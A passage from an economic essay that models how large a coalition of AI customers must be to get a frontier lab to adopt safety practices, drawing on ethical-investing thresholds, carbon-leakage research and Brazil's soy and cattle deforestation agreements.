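When Birch complies alone, it gains the $12 billion the coalition used to spend with Cedar. The $6 billion profit on that spending exceeds the $3.3 billion cost of complying. Cedar loses $1.2 billion after replacement but gains $0.3 billion from the outsiders who leave Birch. When both comply, those outsiders have no careless vendor to switch to, so each lab pays only $3 billion.

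If Cedar refuses, Birch does better by complying. If Cedar complies, Birch does better by refusing. So one vendor complies and wins the whole coalition while the other serves outsiders. Considered alone, Birch would have needed a coalition with 55% of its revenue at this replacement rate, yet here 20% is enough to change one lab's conduct. With $n$ equal vendors, all of them refusing, the threshold for the first to comply is

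$$s^*_{\text{first}} = \frac{C/(mR)+g}{n-r}$$

which is about 9% for two vendors and 3% for four. For the last vendor still refusing, the original formula holds, and the threshold is 55% as before. A coalition can thus win over its first lab fairly easily and never get the last.

The value of this split depends on how much danger comes from Cedar, the lab that refuses. Cedar has lost only 3% of its revenue and develops its models as carelessly as before. If most of the risk comes from the least careful lab, the coalition has gained little beyond a trustworthy supplier for its members. If each lab adds about the same risk, changing the conduct of one of the two is a large gain.

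This result depends on spare chips. Suppose instead that neither vendor has any to spare and both have customers waiting. To take the coalition's business from Cedar, Birch would have to turn away $12 billion of sales to outsiders, who would buy from Cedar instead. Birch would earn the same as before, minus the $3 billion cost of complying, and Cedar would lose nothing. Birch would comply only if the coalition paid at least $3 billion extra on its $24 billion of purchases, a premium of 12.5%.

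### Thresholds in ethical investing

Economists have worked out thresholds of this kind for investors who refuse to hold shares in polluting companies. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, concluded that green investors would need to control more than 20% of funds before any polluting firm reformed. At the time, such investors controlled at most 10%.

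In the model, green investors shun polluting firms and neutral investors will hold shares in any firm. Since fewer investors hold the polluting firms' shares, each holder bears more of the risk and will buy only at a lower price. A polluting firm can pay a fixed sum to become acceptable to green investors, and it does so when the gap between the share prices of reformed and unreformed firms covers that cost.

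Schirnhofer (2010), in *The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment*, sets out the model's equations and numbers. Solving them for the point at which the first firm reforms gives

$$x^* = 1-\frac{N_P\,v}{\tau K}$$

Here $x^*$ is the green share of all investors, $N_P$ is the polluting share of all firms, and $K$ is the cost of reform. The investors' combined tolerance for risk is $\tau$, and $v$ is the part of the variance in a polluting firm's cash flow that investors cannot offset by also holding clean firms. In the main example, half of all firms pollute, $v$ is 75, $\tau$ is 100, and $K$ is 0.5, or 5% of a firm's expected cash flow. The threshold $x^*$ is 25%, and it rises to about 60% if reform costs twice as much.

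It also rises to about 60% if three quarters of firms were acceptable from the start, because neutral investors then have few polluting shares to absorb and need only a small discount to hold them. An AI coalition with many compliant suppliers to choose from has a similar problem, but the cause is reshuffling.

When one polluting firm reforms, the others do not necessarily follow. By the same equations, if half of all investors were green, only about a sixth of the polluting firms would have reformed. Once some firms have reformed, only green investors hold them and only neutral investors hold the unreformed ones, much as Birch and Cedar divide their customers. Firms that were always clean have shareholders of both kinds.

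Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, are far more pessimistic. They calculate how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital, which is the return its investors demand. The effect depends on the fraction of money that is socially conscious, the fraction of firms it avoids, and how closely clean and dirty stocks move together. In the United States, socially conscious investing makes up less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoids about a quarter of firms. Clean and dirty stocks are close substitutes, so other investors need only a slightly higher return to buy the dirty ones. The cost of capital changes by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that socially conscious investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

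That estimate depends on who is willing to buy. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, point out that many funds are passive: they track a broad index and do not buy more of a share because it has become cheaper. With 15% of investors green and 90% of the rest passive, they estimate the effect on the dirtiest firms at 18 to 24 basis points, rising to 41 to 49 if 30% of investors were green. At the other end of their assumptions, the effect is only 1 to 2 basis points. Some AI customers are roughly like passive funds. A company that has built its software around one lab's model, or signed a long contract, may not respond when another lab cuts its price. The more outsiders are like this, the lower the replacement rate.

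Investors may still have influence even when the difference in the cost of capital is small. Dangl and colleagues show that when companies are close to switching, a further rise in green preferences can cause many of them to switch while barely moving prices, because the switching undoes the price effect. As for conduct, *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* followed companies that Norway's oil fund had excluded on ethical grounds. Only 14% changed enough to be readmitted, and some of those might have changed anyway.

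The 80% figure should not be applied to customers. When an investor sells shares, someone else buys them and the company's income doesn't change, but when a customer leaves, income falls at once unless another customer replaces it. If shareholders had $500 billion invested in a lab, an increase of 0.44 basis points would mean it had to earn about $22 million more a year for them. A customer coalition with 2% of Birch's revenue spends $1.2 billion a year there, and even at a replacement rate of 0.8, its departure costs Birch $120 million in profit. Complying would cost far more, $3.3 billion, so the customer coalition fails too, but by a smaller margin.

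The investor models are more useful for identifying what moves the threshold. Costly reforms, easily found replacements and doubts about whether preferences will last all raise it in both settings. But these models have many competing firms, and no single firm can win all the green investors by reforming first. With only a few frontier labs, the first to comply stands to gain much more.

### What one member adds

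A hospital chain invited to join a coalition might answer that somebody else will buy the service anyway. This could mean that outsiders will take up whatever the chain stops buying, or that the chain's purchases are too small to affect what a lab does. The first claim is about the replacement rate, $r$, which the threshold already takes into account. If $r$ is close to one, the claim is true and joining achieves almost nothing. If $r$ is 0.8, outsiders replace four fifths of the withdrawn spending, and the remaining fifth still counts towards the lab's decision.

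The second claim is about the chance of being decisive. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 50% of a vendor's revenue, and the chain would add half a percentage point to a coalition already within that range. The chance that the threshold falls in that half-point is 0.5/40, or 1.25%. If joining costs the chain $2 million a year, it is worth doing when the lab's change of conduct would be worth more than $160 million a year to everyone the chain cares about.

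Two corrections move the 1.25% estimate in opposite directions. If the coalition stands at 20% and the lab, knowing this, still refuses, the threshold is probably not between 10% and 20%, and the chance rises to 0.5/30, or 1.7%. But for a vendor like Birch considered alone, the threshold is 50% or less only if the replacement rate is below about 0.78. If there were a 30% chance that $r$ is too high for any coalition to suffice, the 1.25% would fall to about 0.9%.

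Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends this way of reasoning for moral choices generally. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so only one purchase in every 25 triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm of the purchase is one chicken's suffering. An act that will probably make no difference can therefore still be wrong because of a small chance that it does great harm.

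In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that people usually know more than this about how close the count is to a threshold. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 next time only if sales passed 18,000. One more purchase has almost no chance of being the 18,001st. Budolfson argues that real supply chains also have slack, which absorbs a single customer's decision before its effect reaches the producer.

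His objection is serious for an AI coalition. The 1.25% chance assumes we know only the threshold's range. Suppose good evidence gave a 90% probability that the threshold lies between 35% and 45%, with the other 10% spread evenly over the rest of the range. A member with half a percentage point of demand would then have about a 0.17% chance of crossing the threshold if it joined when the coalition held 20% of demand, and a 4.5% chance if it joined at 40%. A queue of customers long enough to replace the whole coalition is also slack in Budolfson's sense.

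If a coalition has 4% of demand today and the threshold is at least 10%, the next member cannot be decisive alone. Its chance of making a difference depends on how large the coalition might become. If the coalition's eventual size without the hospital chain is equally likely to be anything from zero to 60%, the chain has a chance of 0.5/60, or about 0.8%, of carrying it over any given threshold in that range. Members could also avoid losses from a failed attempt by signing pledges that take effect only when the total reaches an agreed share.

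The objection is strongest for individual consumers. Somebody who pays $20 a month provides four billionths of Birch's revenue, and the same calculation gives a chance of one in a hundred million. A lab is unlikely to notice such a loss among ordinary cancellations. But a customer that provides half a percentage point of Birch's revenue pays $300 million a year, and the lab's managers would certainly notice if it left and would probably ask why. Eighty customers of that size would cover the whole range from 10% to 50%. Kagan's reasoning therefore works better for a hospital chain than for the shopper in his own example.

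Another objection is that there may be no exact threshold. Budolfson credits Julia Nefsky with important criticisms of the idea that every collective problem has one. In some cases, each contribution is too small for anyone to notice, and there is no definite point at which the result becomes harmful. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such imperceptible effects in 1984, and Budolfson notes that a 1975 paper by Glover inspired him.

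A lab may start sending every model to outside testers, or building sealed environments, only when the coalition's share reaches a definite threshold. But the number of days it gives the testers may rise gradually with that share. A member that adds half a point might then get the lab to allow a few more hours of testing, which could reveal a dangerous fault. Nefsky's criticism would apply only if no such addition ever affected anyone's safety, which seems unlikely for testing.

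## Simulations and statistical studies of carbon leakage

The threshold for a vendor like Birch depends heavily on how much of the coalition's spending outsiders replace, and nobody has measured that for AI. Climate economists have often estimated a related quantity, the share of a country's emission cuts that is offset by higher emissions abroad. Their estimates range from slightly below zero to 90%, depending on both the method and the policy.

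### Two ways to estimate a leakage rate

A simulation estimates leakage before a policy starts. Economists usually use a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for the industries, households and trade of every region, fitted to real data. They solve for the prices at which every market balances, add a carbon price in some countries, and solve again. Only the carbon price differs between the two runs, so any rise in emissions abroad is due to it. But the estimate depends on assumptions, such as how readily buyers switch from domestic to foreign steel and how far coal and oil producers cut output when fuel prices fall.

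The Energy Modeling Forum, an international platform for comparing such models, ran several of them on the same data and policy in an exercise called EMF 29. Under that policy, a coalition of developed countries cuts world emissions by 10%. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Rutherford and Balistreri, 2012) reports leakage rates from 5% to 19%, with a mean of 12%. Because the data and policy were the same, the spread comes from differences between the models.

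A statistical study uses records from after costs changed and compares industries or countries where they rose a lot with others where they rose little. The IMF's estimate of 25% comes from Misch and Wingender's *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (2021). They studied energy prices, because carbon prices had varied too little in the past to reveal much. Their data cover 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. When a sector's energy price rose by 10%, its emissions fell by about 5%, and the carbon emitted in making its exports fell by about 3%. Imports barely changed. They combined these results into a leakage rate for each country:

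$$L = \frac{0.321X + 0.016M}{0.523Y}$$

Here $X$ is the carbon emitted in making the country's exports, $M$ is the carbon emitted in making its imports, and $Y$ is its own emissions. The formula assumes that people abroad consume as much carbon as before, so producers elsewhere make whatever the country stops exporting. Leakage is 7% for the United States, whose exports account for little of its emissions, and 38% for Austria. The 25% is a simple average in which Luxembourg counts as much as China. Weighting the countries by their emissions gives about 15%.

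That is close to the OECD's estimate of 13%, which has a narrower basis. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing policies?*, used satellite data to track emissions from cement and steel plants in 140 countries. A carbon price $1 a tonne higher reduced a plant's emissions by 1.3% on average. They then estimated how differences in carbon prices changed trade between countries, and found that extra imports offset 13% of the reduction. The abstract of the full paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, calls the figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

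A later OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The average leakage rate is 14% but the median is only about 3%, so leakage is slight in most cases and severe in a few, especially in basic metals and small open economies. The paper also found that carbon taxes and carbon markets made imports larger and more carbon-intensive, whereas the earlier OECD paper, by Teusch and colleagues, found no shift towards dirtier suppliers.

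The IMF and OECD estimates leave out the fuel-price channel. This is a serious gap for anyone applying them to AI, where spare computing capacity is the closest equivalent to cheap fuel.

### How leakage falls with coverage

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of carbon markets, in which a government caps total emissions and companies trade allowances to emit. In the 25 simulation studies with comparable results, leakage ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Across 217 estimates from these studies, the leakage rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower when a policy covered another 10 percentage points of world emissions, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 7 points based on the standard error. The level of the carbon price made almost no difference.

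This is the closest counterpart in climate research to a measured effect of coalition size, though it compares simulations, not real coalitions. It also suggests that enlarging a coalition reduces leakage only slowly by itself. Increasing the coalition's share of world emissions from a tenth to a fifth would lower an average leakage rate of 27% to about 22%.

Even so, the effect is about twice as strong as the price formula for a withdrawn purchase implies. In that formula, if outsiders' elasticity is 1 and the supply elasticity is set so that leakage is 27% at 10% coverage, doubling coverage lowers leakage by only about 2 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the formula treats all members alike, while in the simulations leakage depends heavily on who joins. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which leakage through industrial competition falls from 28% to 3% if China joins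 the European Union's effort. China has a large market and carbon-intensive industry, so it would otherwise have made much of what Europe stopped making. They also cite a study that stresses the need to include fuel-exporting countries because of leakage through fuel prices.

A coalition of AI buyers might likewise gain more by recruiting a software company that would otherwise have bought the spare capacity than by recruiting a hospital chain of the same size that would not have.

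Part of the coverage effect comes from how leakage is counted. In Misch and Wingender's figures, the separate leakage rates of 15 western European countries average about 24%, weighted by emissions. Treated as a single bloc, the same countries have a rate of 15%, because production that moves from Belgium to France no longer counts as leakage. Similarly, once two banks that buy from the same lab have both joined the coalition, neither can buy what the other gives up.

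### Why later measurements often find less

Grubb, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Carbon Leakage, Consumption, and Trade*, conclude that studies find no evidence of leakage caused by climate policies. They attribute this partly to shielding, such as the free allowances the European Union gave its most exposed industries. With these allowances, a steelmaker had little reason to move abroad but could still earn money by cutting emissions and selling its spare allowances. They consider this shielding incompatible with deep emissions cuts, and they do not rule out higher leakage if it ends and carbon prices rise.

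There are still good reasons to take the low measurements of leakage seriously. Teusch and colleagues found that emissions from cement and steel plants under a carbon price stayed level between 2015 and 2022, while those from other plants rose. Regulated plants apparently did change how they worked, with only moderate leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled the statistical studies of international trade and found an effect indistinguishable from zero. However, that result rests on only three studies, and most research on the European market covers years when free allowances were generous. A coalition of AI buyers could similarly find little leakage if its conditions cost the labs almost nothing.

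Simulations tend to give higher leakage rates than statistical studies for two other reasons. They can impose a carbon price much higher than any government had tried when the statisticians collected their data. They can also include every channel of leakage at once, whereas a statistical comparison between countries will hardly detect the effect of a fall in the world oil price, because it reaches all countries together.

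Companies tend to shift production by building their next plant elsewhere, which is slower and harder to detect than moving an existing factory. Grubb and colleagues call the idea of companies moving their factories simplistic, because heavy plant is expensive and hard to move. In the review by Chen and colleagues, the clearest statistical evidence of leakage was in investment. Companies covered by China's pilot carbon markets were already shifting investment to other regions within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. The investment studies count subsidiaries or the value of investments, so they do not show how many tonnes of emissions moved.

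Simulations do not always give higher leakage rates than statistical studies. The mean rate in the EMF 29 simulations, 12%, is below the IMF's statistical estimate of 25%. Rates also differ between types of model. Chen and colleagues found that general equilibrium models give rates about 17 percentage points lower than simpler models, many of which cover only energy or a single industry. The claim that simulations overstate leakage depends mostly on comparing them with the European studies that found no leakage.

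Some measured effects are the opposite of leakage. One study in the review found that companies regulated by the Tokyo and Saitama carbon markets also cut emissions at their unregulated sites. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be to adopt a safety practice for the coalition and then use it everywhere.

### Electricity trade and contract reshuffling

Simulations and later measurements agree best about electricity in the United States, where some states price carbon from power plants but share a grid with neighbours that do not. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation that estimated leakage from California's carbon market at 45%. Statistical studies of the northeastern states' joint carbon market found that utilities imported more power, mainly from nearby gas plants. Coal-fired generation outside the regulated states rose slightly. The estimated rise in other generation is larger, but its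 margin of error includes zero.

Leakage can occur when production moves, as when a gas plant across the border runs for more hours, or when contracts move while every plant runs as before. Suppose a Californian utility buys power from a coal plant outside California, causing 100 tonnes of emissions, and a utility in another state buys the same amount of power from a hydroelectric dam. If the two exchange suppliers, California's recorded emissions fall by 100 tonnes and the other state's rise by 100. Leakage on these contracts is 100%, and the only change is which utility buys from which plant.

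California's rules left room for such exchanges, as Bushnell and colleagues had warned, but it is hard to say how common they became. The statistical studies test for extra generation outside the regulated states, and a pure exchange of contracts produces none. The simulated 45% does not isolate these exchanges either. The electricity evidence supports leakage between neighbouring states fairly well, but it includes no measured rate of reshuffling.

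Grubb and colleagues consider leakage in electricity unlikely except where large power lines cross the border, as they do around California. AI has no such bottleneck, because a lab can serve a new customer over the internet from the same data centre, subject to export rules and laws on where data may be kept. Swapping customers should therefore be easier for labs than for power plants.

### Charging for carbon at the border

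A border carbon adjustment charges importers roughly the carbon price they would have paid if they had made the goods domestically. In its full form, it also refunds the carbon price on exports, so that domestic companies can compete abroad. The European Union's version covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen. Importers buy certificates at the price of European allowances (Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz, 2024, *The European Union's CBAM*). The charge applies to imports from January 2026 and rises gradually until 2034, as European producers lose their free allowances.

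Estimates of how much border adjustments reduce leakage vary widely. Across the simulations Chen and colleagues reviewed, leakage rates were about 8 percentage points lower with a border adjustment. *Do border carbon adjustments help reduce global emissions?* (2024), a University of Wisconsin–Madison article about Rutherford's research, gives before-and-after figures that can be compared with EMF 29's. So does *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders*, a Down To Earth news report on a simulation of a European carbon price of $100 a tonne.

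| Simulation | Leakage without border adjustment | Leakage with it |
|---|---|---|
| EMF 29, developed countries (Böhringer and colleagues) | 5–19%, mean 12% | 2–12%, mean 8% |
| A coalition of countries (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | 25% | 15–20% |
| The European Union alone (Down To Earth) | 40% | 15% |

Some leakage remains in every case. Rutherford explains that other countries sell only a small fraction of their exports to the coalition, and that no border charge can control fuel prices. A coalition of AI buyers faces a severe form of this limit, because its members can refuse non-compliant AI in everything they buy but cannot stop a lab from selling its spare capacity cheaply to a customer who has no dealings with them.

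Border charges also invite reshuffling, as with the steelmaker's clean and dirty plants. One remedy IISD describes is to charge every producer according to its country's average emissions. A clean producer in a dirty country then pays too much and has no reason to stay clean, so IISD suggests letting individual producers challenge the average with their own data. A coalition of AI buyers could similarly judge a lab by the average of everything it develops, or by its worst practice, rather than by the record of the particular model on offer. This amounts to a firm-wide condition, and it is fairer in AI than in steel because a lab controls all of its own models, while a steelmaker does not control the other producers in its country.

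### AI inside other software

The European charge began with basic materials, which leaves a gap for goods made from them. A manufacturer abroad can build a car from steel on which no one has paid a carbon price, then sell it in Europe without paying the charge. Extending the charge to finished goods closes the gap but makes the paperwork much harder, since each product has many inputs from many countries. IISD adds that the benefit of extending it shrinks further down the supply chain, because most of the carbon comes from making the basic materials.

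Regulated companies can also buy more of their inputs from unregulated suppliers. Wang (2025), in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, studied what European industries bought after carbon policy tightened unexpectedly. Carbon-intensive goods from eight large emerging economies rose as a share of their inputs by about 0.2 percentage points after two years, and the share then returned to normal. For comparison, that share grew from about 4.5% to just over 6% between 2000 and 2020. The effect was small and temporary, which suggests companies found other ways to adapt.

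Many customers use AI through other products. A hospital that has stopped buying from Birch may still use medical-records software that sends its queries to Birch's model. A flow-down clause, a contract term that makes a buyer's suppliers apply the same condition to their own purchases, would oblige the software company to use a compliant lab.

The effect of a clause that binds suppliers depends on which of their AI purchases it covers. Suppose the coalition's direct purchases provide 15% of Birch's revenue. Software companies that supply the coalition provide another 8%, with 2 points spent on serving the coalition and 6 on serving other customers. A clause limited to the software that members use brings the coalition's total to 17%, and the software companies can comply by reshuffling, running another lab's model for hospitals and Birch's for everyone else. A clause covering all the AI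 the suppliers buy brings the total to 23%, just above Birch's threshold of 22% at a replacement rate of 0.5.

Some suppliers would rather lose the coalition as a customer than change labs for all their customers. If suppliers that account for half of that spending refused to change, and the coalition then stopped buying from them, Birch would stand to lose 20% of its revenue, and the coalition would fall short.

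Tracing should at least be easier than it is for carbon. There are few frontier labs, and a software company normally knows whose model it pays for, whereas a carmaker may have to trace emissions from hundreds of suppliers. Tracing gets harder when the software company buys a component from a third company that uses a model of its own.

### Penalising those who stay outside

The wider clause penalises outsiders, because a software company that keeps buying from Birch for its other customers loses the coalition's business. In climate policy, the best-known design of this kind is the climate club, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus in 2015. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries that do not join. The tariff applies to clean and dirty goods alike because it is meant to make staying out expensive, whereas a border adjustment is meant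 to offset a difference in carbon costs, so charges on clean imports are low. Nordhaus's modelling suggested that small tariffs could hold a large coalition together, and that without penalties only coalitions making minimal cuts would be stable.

More recent designs are also meant to make joining cheaper. The Salata Institute's *Online Technical Modeling Appendix* (2026) describes a coalition that includes the European Union, China and Brazil. In one version, rich members charge at least $75 a tonne, upper-middle-income members $50 and poorer members $25, and the border charge is $75. An AI coalition could similarly ask less of small clinics than of large banks, for instance by exempting the clinics from the flow-down clause.

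There is some evidence that carbon charges at the border change other countries' policies. Mehling and colleagues doubt that the European charge will prevent much leakage, but they document trading partners that sped up or extended their own carbon pricing in response to it. Leakage rates calculated with foreign policies held fixed omit this effect. Border adjustments also raise outsiders' share of the economic loss. In EMF 29, regulated countries lost about three times as much as other countries when there was no border adjustment, and about the same amount when there was one. Böhringer and colleagues warn that such coercion can backfire and lead to trade conflicts.

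A private coalition has far less power over outsiders than a customs authority does. It can pressure companies that want to sell to it, such as software suppliers and consultants, though even this could raise antitrust problems. It cannot pressure a foreign army or a home subscriber, so it can only influence what the lab offers them.

### Applying the rates to AI

None of these percentages can be used directly to calculate a vendor's threshold, because they are based on tonnes of carbon and the threshold depends on how much revenue outsiders replace.

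Carbon leakage estimates probably understate how much demand would leak in AI in the short run. If a coalition has 20% of the market and outsiders' demand elasticity is 1, leakage would be as low as 25% only if the supply elasticity were at least 2.4, meaning that labs would withdraw 2.4% of their capacity for every 1% fall in price. A steelmaker that cuts output saves on ore, fuel and perhaps wages, but a lab that has already paid for its chips saves little by leaving them idle. The carbon estimates become a better guide over several years, as labs adjust their chip orders.

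Compliance costs also work differently for AI labs. A carbon price adds to the cost of each tonne of steel, so the regulated steelmaker has to charge more or earn less on every sale, and its foreign rivals gain customers. The cost of outside testing and sealed environments is mostly fixed, so a lab that has paid it has little reason to raise its price to buyers outside the coalition. Leakage from a compliant lab to a careless rival should therefore be weaker than in steel, unless the conditions delay new models and customers leave because of the delay.

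The frontier AI market also has fewer sellers. The carbon studies average over many plants or whole industries, so one company's decision hardly affects the result. With a handful of frontier labs, leakage could be close to zero or close to 100% depending on whether one of them has a queue of customers that month. An average over many hypothetical AI markets would therefore be of little use to a coalition buying in a single real market.

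The finding on investment probably applies to AI better than any of the leakage rates. A lab that refuses the conditions might sign a long contract to build data centres for a defence ministry, or design its next model around customers who want fewer safeguards. Sales figures from the coalition's first year would show little of this, just as early trade figures showed little about where companies planned to build their next plants.

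## Field studies of buyers who set conditions together

A coalition of AI buyers could only refuse to buy, whereas a government can impose a carbon price by law. For years, companies that trade soybeans, beef and palm oil have threatened to refuse to buy from suppliers that clear forest. Satellites record where forest disappears, so researchers can check whether those suppliers cleared less of it or only found other buyers.

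### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In April 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking newly cleared Amazon rainforest to three American soy traders, Cargill, Bunge and Archer Daniels Midland, and to restaurant chains such as McDonald's. *Brazil's Beef and Soy Moratoria on Deforestation* (Rausch and Gibbs, 2022) reports that McDonald's gave up using Amazon soy to produce its European Chicken McNuggets within hours of the first protests. Cargill negotiated with Greenpeace for two months. That July, two Brazilian trade associations announced that their members would stop buying soy from newly deforested land in the Amazon. Those members handled 90% of the trade in Amazon soy, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020).

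The condition applies to fields, not whole farms. Traders refuse soy from land cleared after a cut-off date, originally July 2006 and later July 2008. Each year a working group of traders, environmental groups and government agencies maps the soy fields in the main growing areas and compares them with the government's satellite records of deforestation. The group then lists the farms that broke the rule, and traders have to check the list before they buy.

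*Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, by Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, compared soy expansion before and after the agreement. About 30% of the expansion replaced forest beforehand and only about 1% did afterwards, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). This does not prove that the moratorium saved any forest, because Brazil's government was creating protected areas and punishing illegal clearing in the same years. Farmers could also have planted soy on old pasture while the displaced ranchers cleared new forest for their cattle, which would not have changed the 1% figure.

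Heilmayr and colleagues addressed both problems by measuring all forest loss, whatever replaced the trees, and by making several comparisons at once. They sampled nearly 280,000 forested points in the Amazon and the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna region that the moratorium does not cover. Some points were suitable for growing soy and others were not. After 2006, yearly deforestation in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. The moratorium cannot explain all of that difference, because the equivalent difference in the Cerrado was 0.42 points. In the full model, which combines these comparisons and controls for other differences, the moratorium reduced yearly deforestation by an estimated 0.66 points.

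Deforestation on the Amazon's soy land was about 35% lower than it would have been without the soy moratorium, which saved some 18,000 square kilometres of forest in a decade. The margin of error is roughly half of each figure. The moratorium accounts for about a quarter of the total decline in deforestation on that land since the early 2000s. Public policy and lower crop prices probably explain much of the rest.

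The traders' market share was not enough to reduce deforestation by itself. Heilmayr and colleagues found that deforestation fell by 1.53 points where the working group monitored fields and farmers had entered their boundaries in the public land registry. They found no detectable effect where both safeguards were missing, although the moratorium formally applied there too. Registration was not enough by itself either. Gibbs and colleagues report that nearly a quarter of Amazon deforestation in the state of Mato Grosso in 2014 took place on registered properties. A coalition of AI buyers that demanded sealed computing environments but never inspected them would be in much the same position as the traders in unmonitored areas.

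Complying was also cheap. Rausch and Gibbs explain that most established soy farms had old cleared land to expand onto and little forest suitable for soy. The Amazon's soy harvest grew from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School, an environmental school at the University of California. Most of the cost probably fell on people outside the soy business, who might otherwise have cleared forest in the hope of selling the land to a soy farmer. In the threshold formula, the traders combined a very large share with a very low compliance cost, so we cannot infer from their success how small a coalition would have been enough.

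### Whether the clearing moved elsewhere

Heilmayr and colleagues did not find more clearing in the Cerrado just across the Amazon boundary than deeper inside it, which they would have expected if many soy farmers looking for new land had gone there. They also found no significant rise in clearing for purposes other than soy. Such a rise would have suggested that displaced ranchers were moving into the forest. However, they could not rule out leakage to more distant places.

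The modelling study *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* reaches a less favourable result. It estimates that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offsets 43 to 50% of the deforestation that existing and proposed soy policies prevent. At the top of that range, the moratorium's net saving would be about 9,000 square kilometres instead of 18,000. Less than 3% of the prevented deforestation leaks abroad, because the soy production that moves to the United States uses existing farmland.

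Both results could be right. If the moratorium made soy slightly scarcer, farmers across Brazil had a reason to clear a little more land. Comparing one part of the Cerrado with another would not reveal an increase in clearing that happened in both, just as statistical studies of carbon leakage can miss the effects of a lower world oil price.

The traders' 90% share also applied only to the Amazon. In the Cerrado, companies with no-deforestation commitments handled less than half of soy exports. Similarly, a group of hospitals could buy 90% of the AI sold for reading medical scans and still be a minor customer of every frontier lab.

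### The antitrust case against the moratorium

Farmers' groups objected that the moratorium penalised land clearing that Brazilian law allowed, and members of President Bolsonaro's government sided with them in 2019. In late September 2025 the antitrust regulator, CADE, ordered the moratorium suspended from 1 January 2026, according to *Amazon Soy Moratorium* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Nelson Institute's *No soy, no deforestation* said its future depended on a Supreme Court decision. In *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, Rausch, Reis and colleagues write of the moratorium's "likely demise" after the legal and political challenges, and expect deforestation to increase as a result.

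A coalition may therefore face an upper limit on its size as well as a threshold. An agreement among buyers with 90% of a market leaves suppliers almost nowhere else to sell. That gives the buyers their leverage, but also gives suppliers good grounds to complain to a competition authority. Antitrust law differs between countries, and a regulator might treat a safety condition more leniently than a ban on legal farming, but an AI coalition would need legal advice well before it approached that share.

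The soy farmers can also easily reverse their change of conduct, because it involved no sunk cost comparable to a lab's spending on sealed environments. A farmer who left forest standing to comply can clear it the following season.

### Cattle that pass through unmonitored ranches

Greenpeace and Brazil's federal prosecutors tried to do the same for beef in 2009. The prosecutors sued or threatened to sue slaughterhouses until they agreed not to buy cattle from illegally deforested land. The four largest meatpackers also signed a stricter agreement with Greenpeace, known as the G4, which ruled out any deforestation after October 2009.

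Coverage was broad but uneven. Rausch and Gibbs report that nearly 75% of the meatpackers under state or federal inspection eventually signed agreements with the prosecutors. In Pará, the state with the most deforestation, the G4 companies had only 26% of the market, less than half their share in other states (Re Soil Foundation, 2023). The University of Cambridge estimates that all commitments together covered 82% of exported beef, while The Cattle Site's *Companies’ zero-deforestation commitments could halve cattle-driven deforestation in Brazil's Amazon* gives over 99% for the G4 alone. But a large amount of the beef that Brazilians ate came from companies without a commitment.

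The agreements worked, judging by the ranches that sold to the signatories. Gibbs and co-authors (2015) studied how ranchers and slaughterhouses responded, and found that ranchers who supplied the signatories registered their land nearly two years before their neighbours. Of those surveyed, 85% said the agreements were the reason. Gibbs and co-authors also found that deforestation on the supplying ranches fell significantly.

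The effect disappears when neighbouring properties are included. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017), in *Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage*, looked at the whole area around each slaughterhouse. They compared areas whose slaughterhouses came under the agreements at different times, in some cases because a signatory bought the slaughterhouse. On properties that joined the land registry early, which the signatories could see, the agreements prevented about 6% of deforestation. Properties that registered later lost enough extra forest to offset this, so by the end of 2014 there was no average effect, and leakage within these areas was about 100%.

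Ranchers had two easy ways around the rule. News Sniffer's *Brazil beef industry pledges cut Amazon deforestation* reports that some told researchers they could drive past a slaughterhouse owned by JBS, the largest meatpacker, and sell to the one next door. They could also sell through another ranch, because cattle typically pass through two or three farms before slaughter and the meatpackers monitored only the last. A calf could grow up on newly cleared land and then move to a compliant ranch for fattening.

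A later study, led by Levy, is more encouraging. It traced the links between farming regions, slaughterhouses and companies from 2010 to 2018. The companies' commitments reduced cattle-driven clearing by 15%, or 7,000 square kilometres, according to Global Trade Review's *Greater action on deforestation pledges needed to halt Amazon loss, study finds*. Adoption by every cattle company would have saved 24,000 square kilometres, about half of the total. The result may differ from Alix-Garcia and Gibbs's because the study covered a longer period or because it focused on the G4, the best-enforced agreement. The projection for full adoption is less certain than the 15%. Rejected cattle would have had no other slaughterhouse to go to, which would tend to increase the effect, but companies that join reluctantly may not monitor their suppliers as well.

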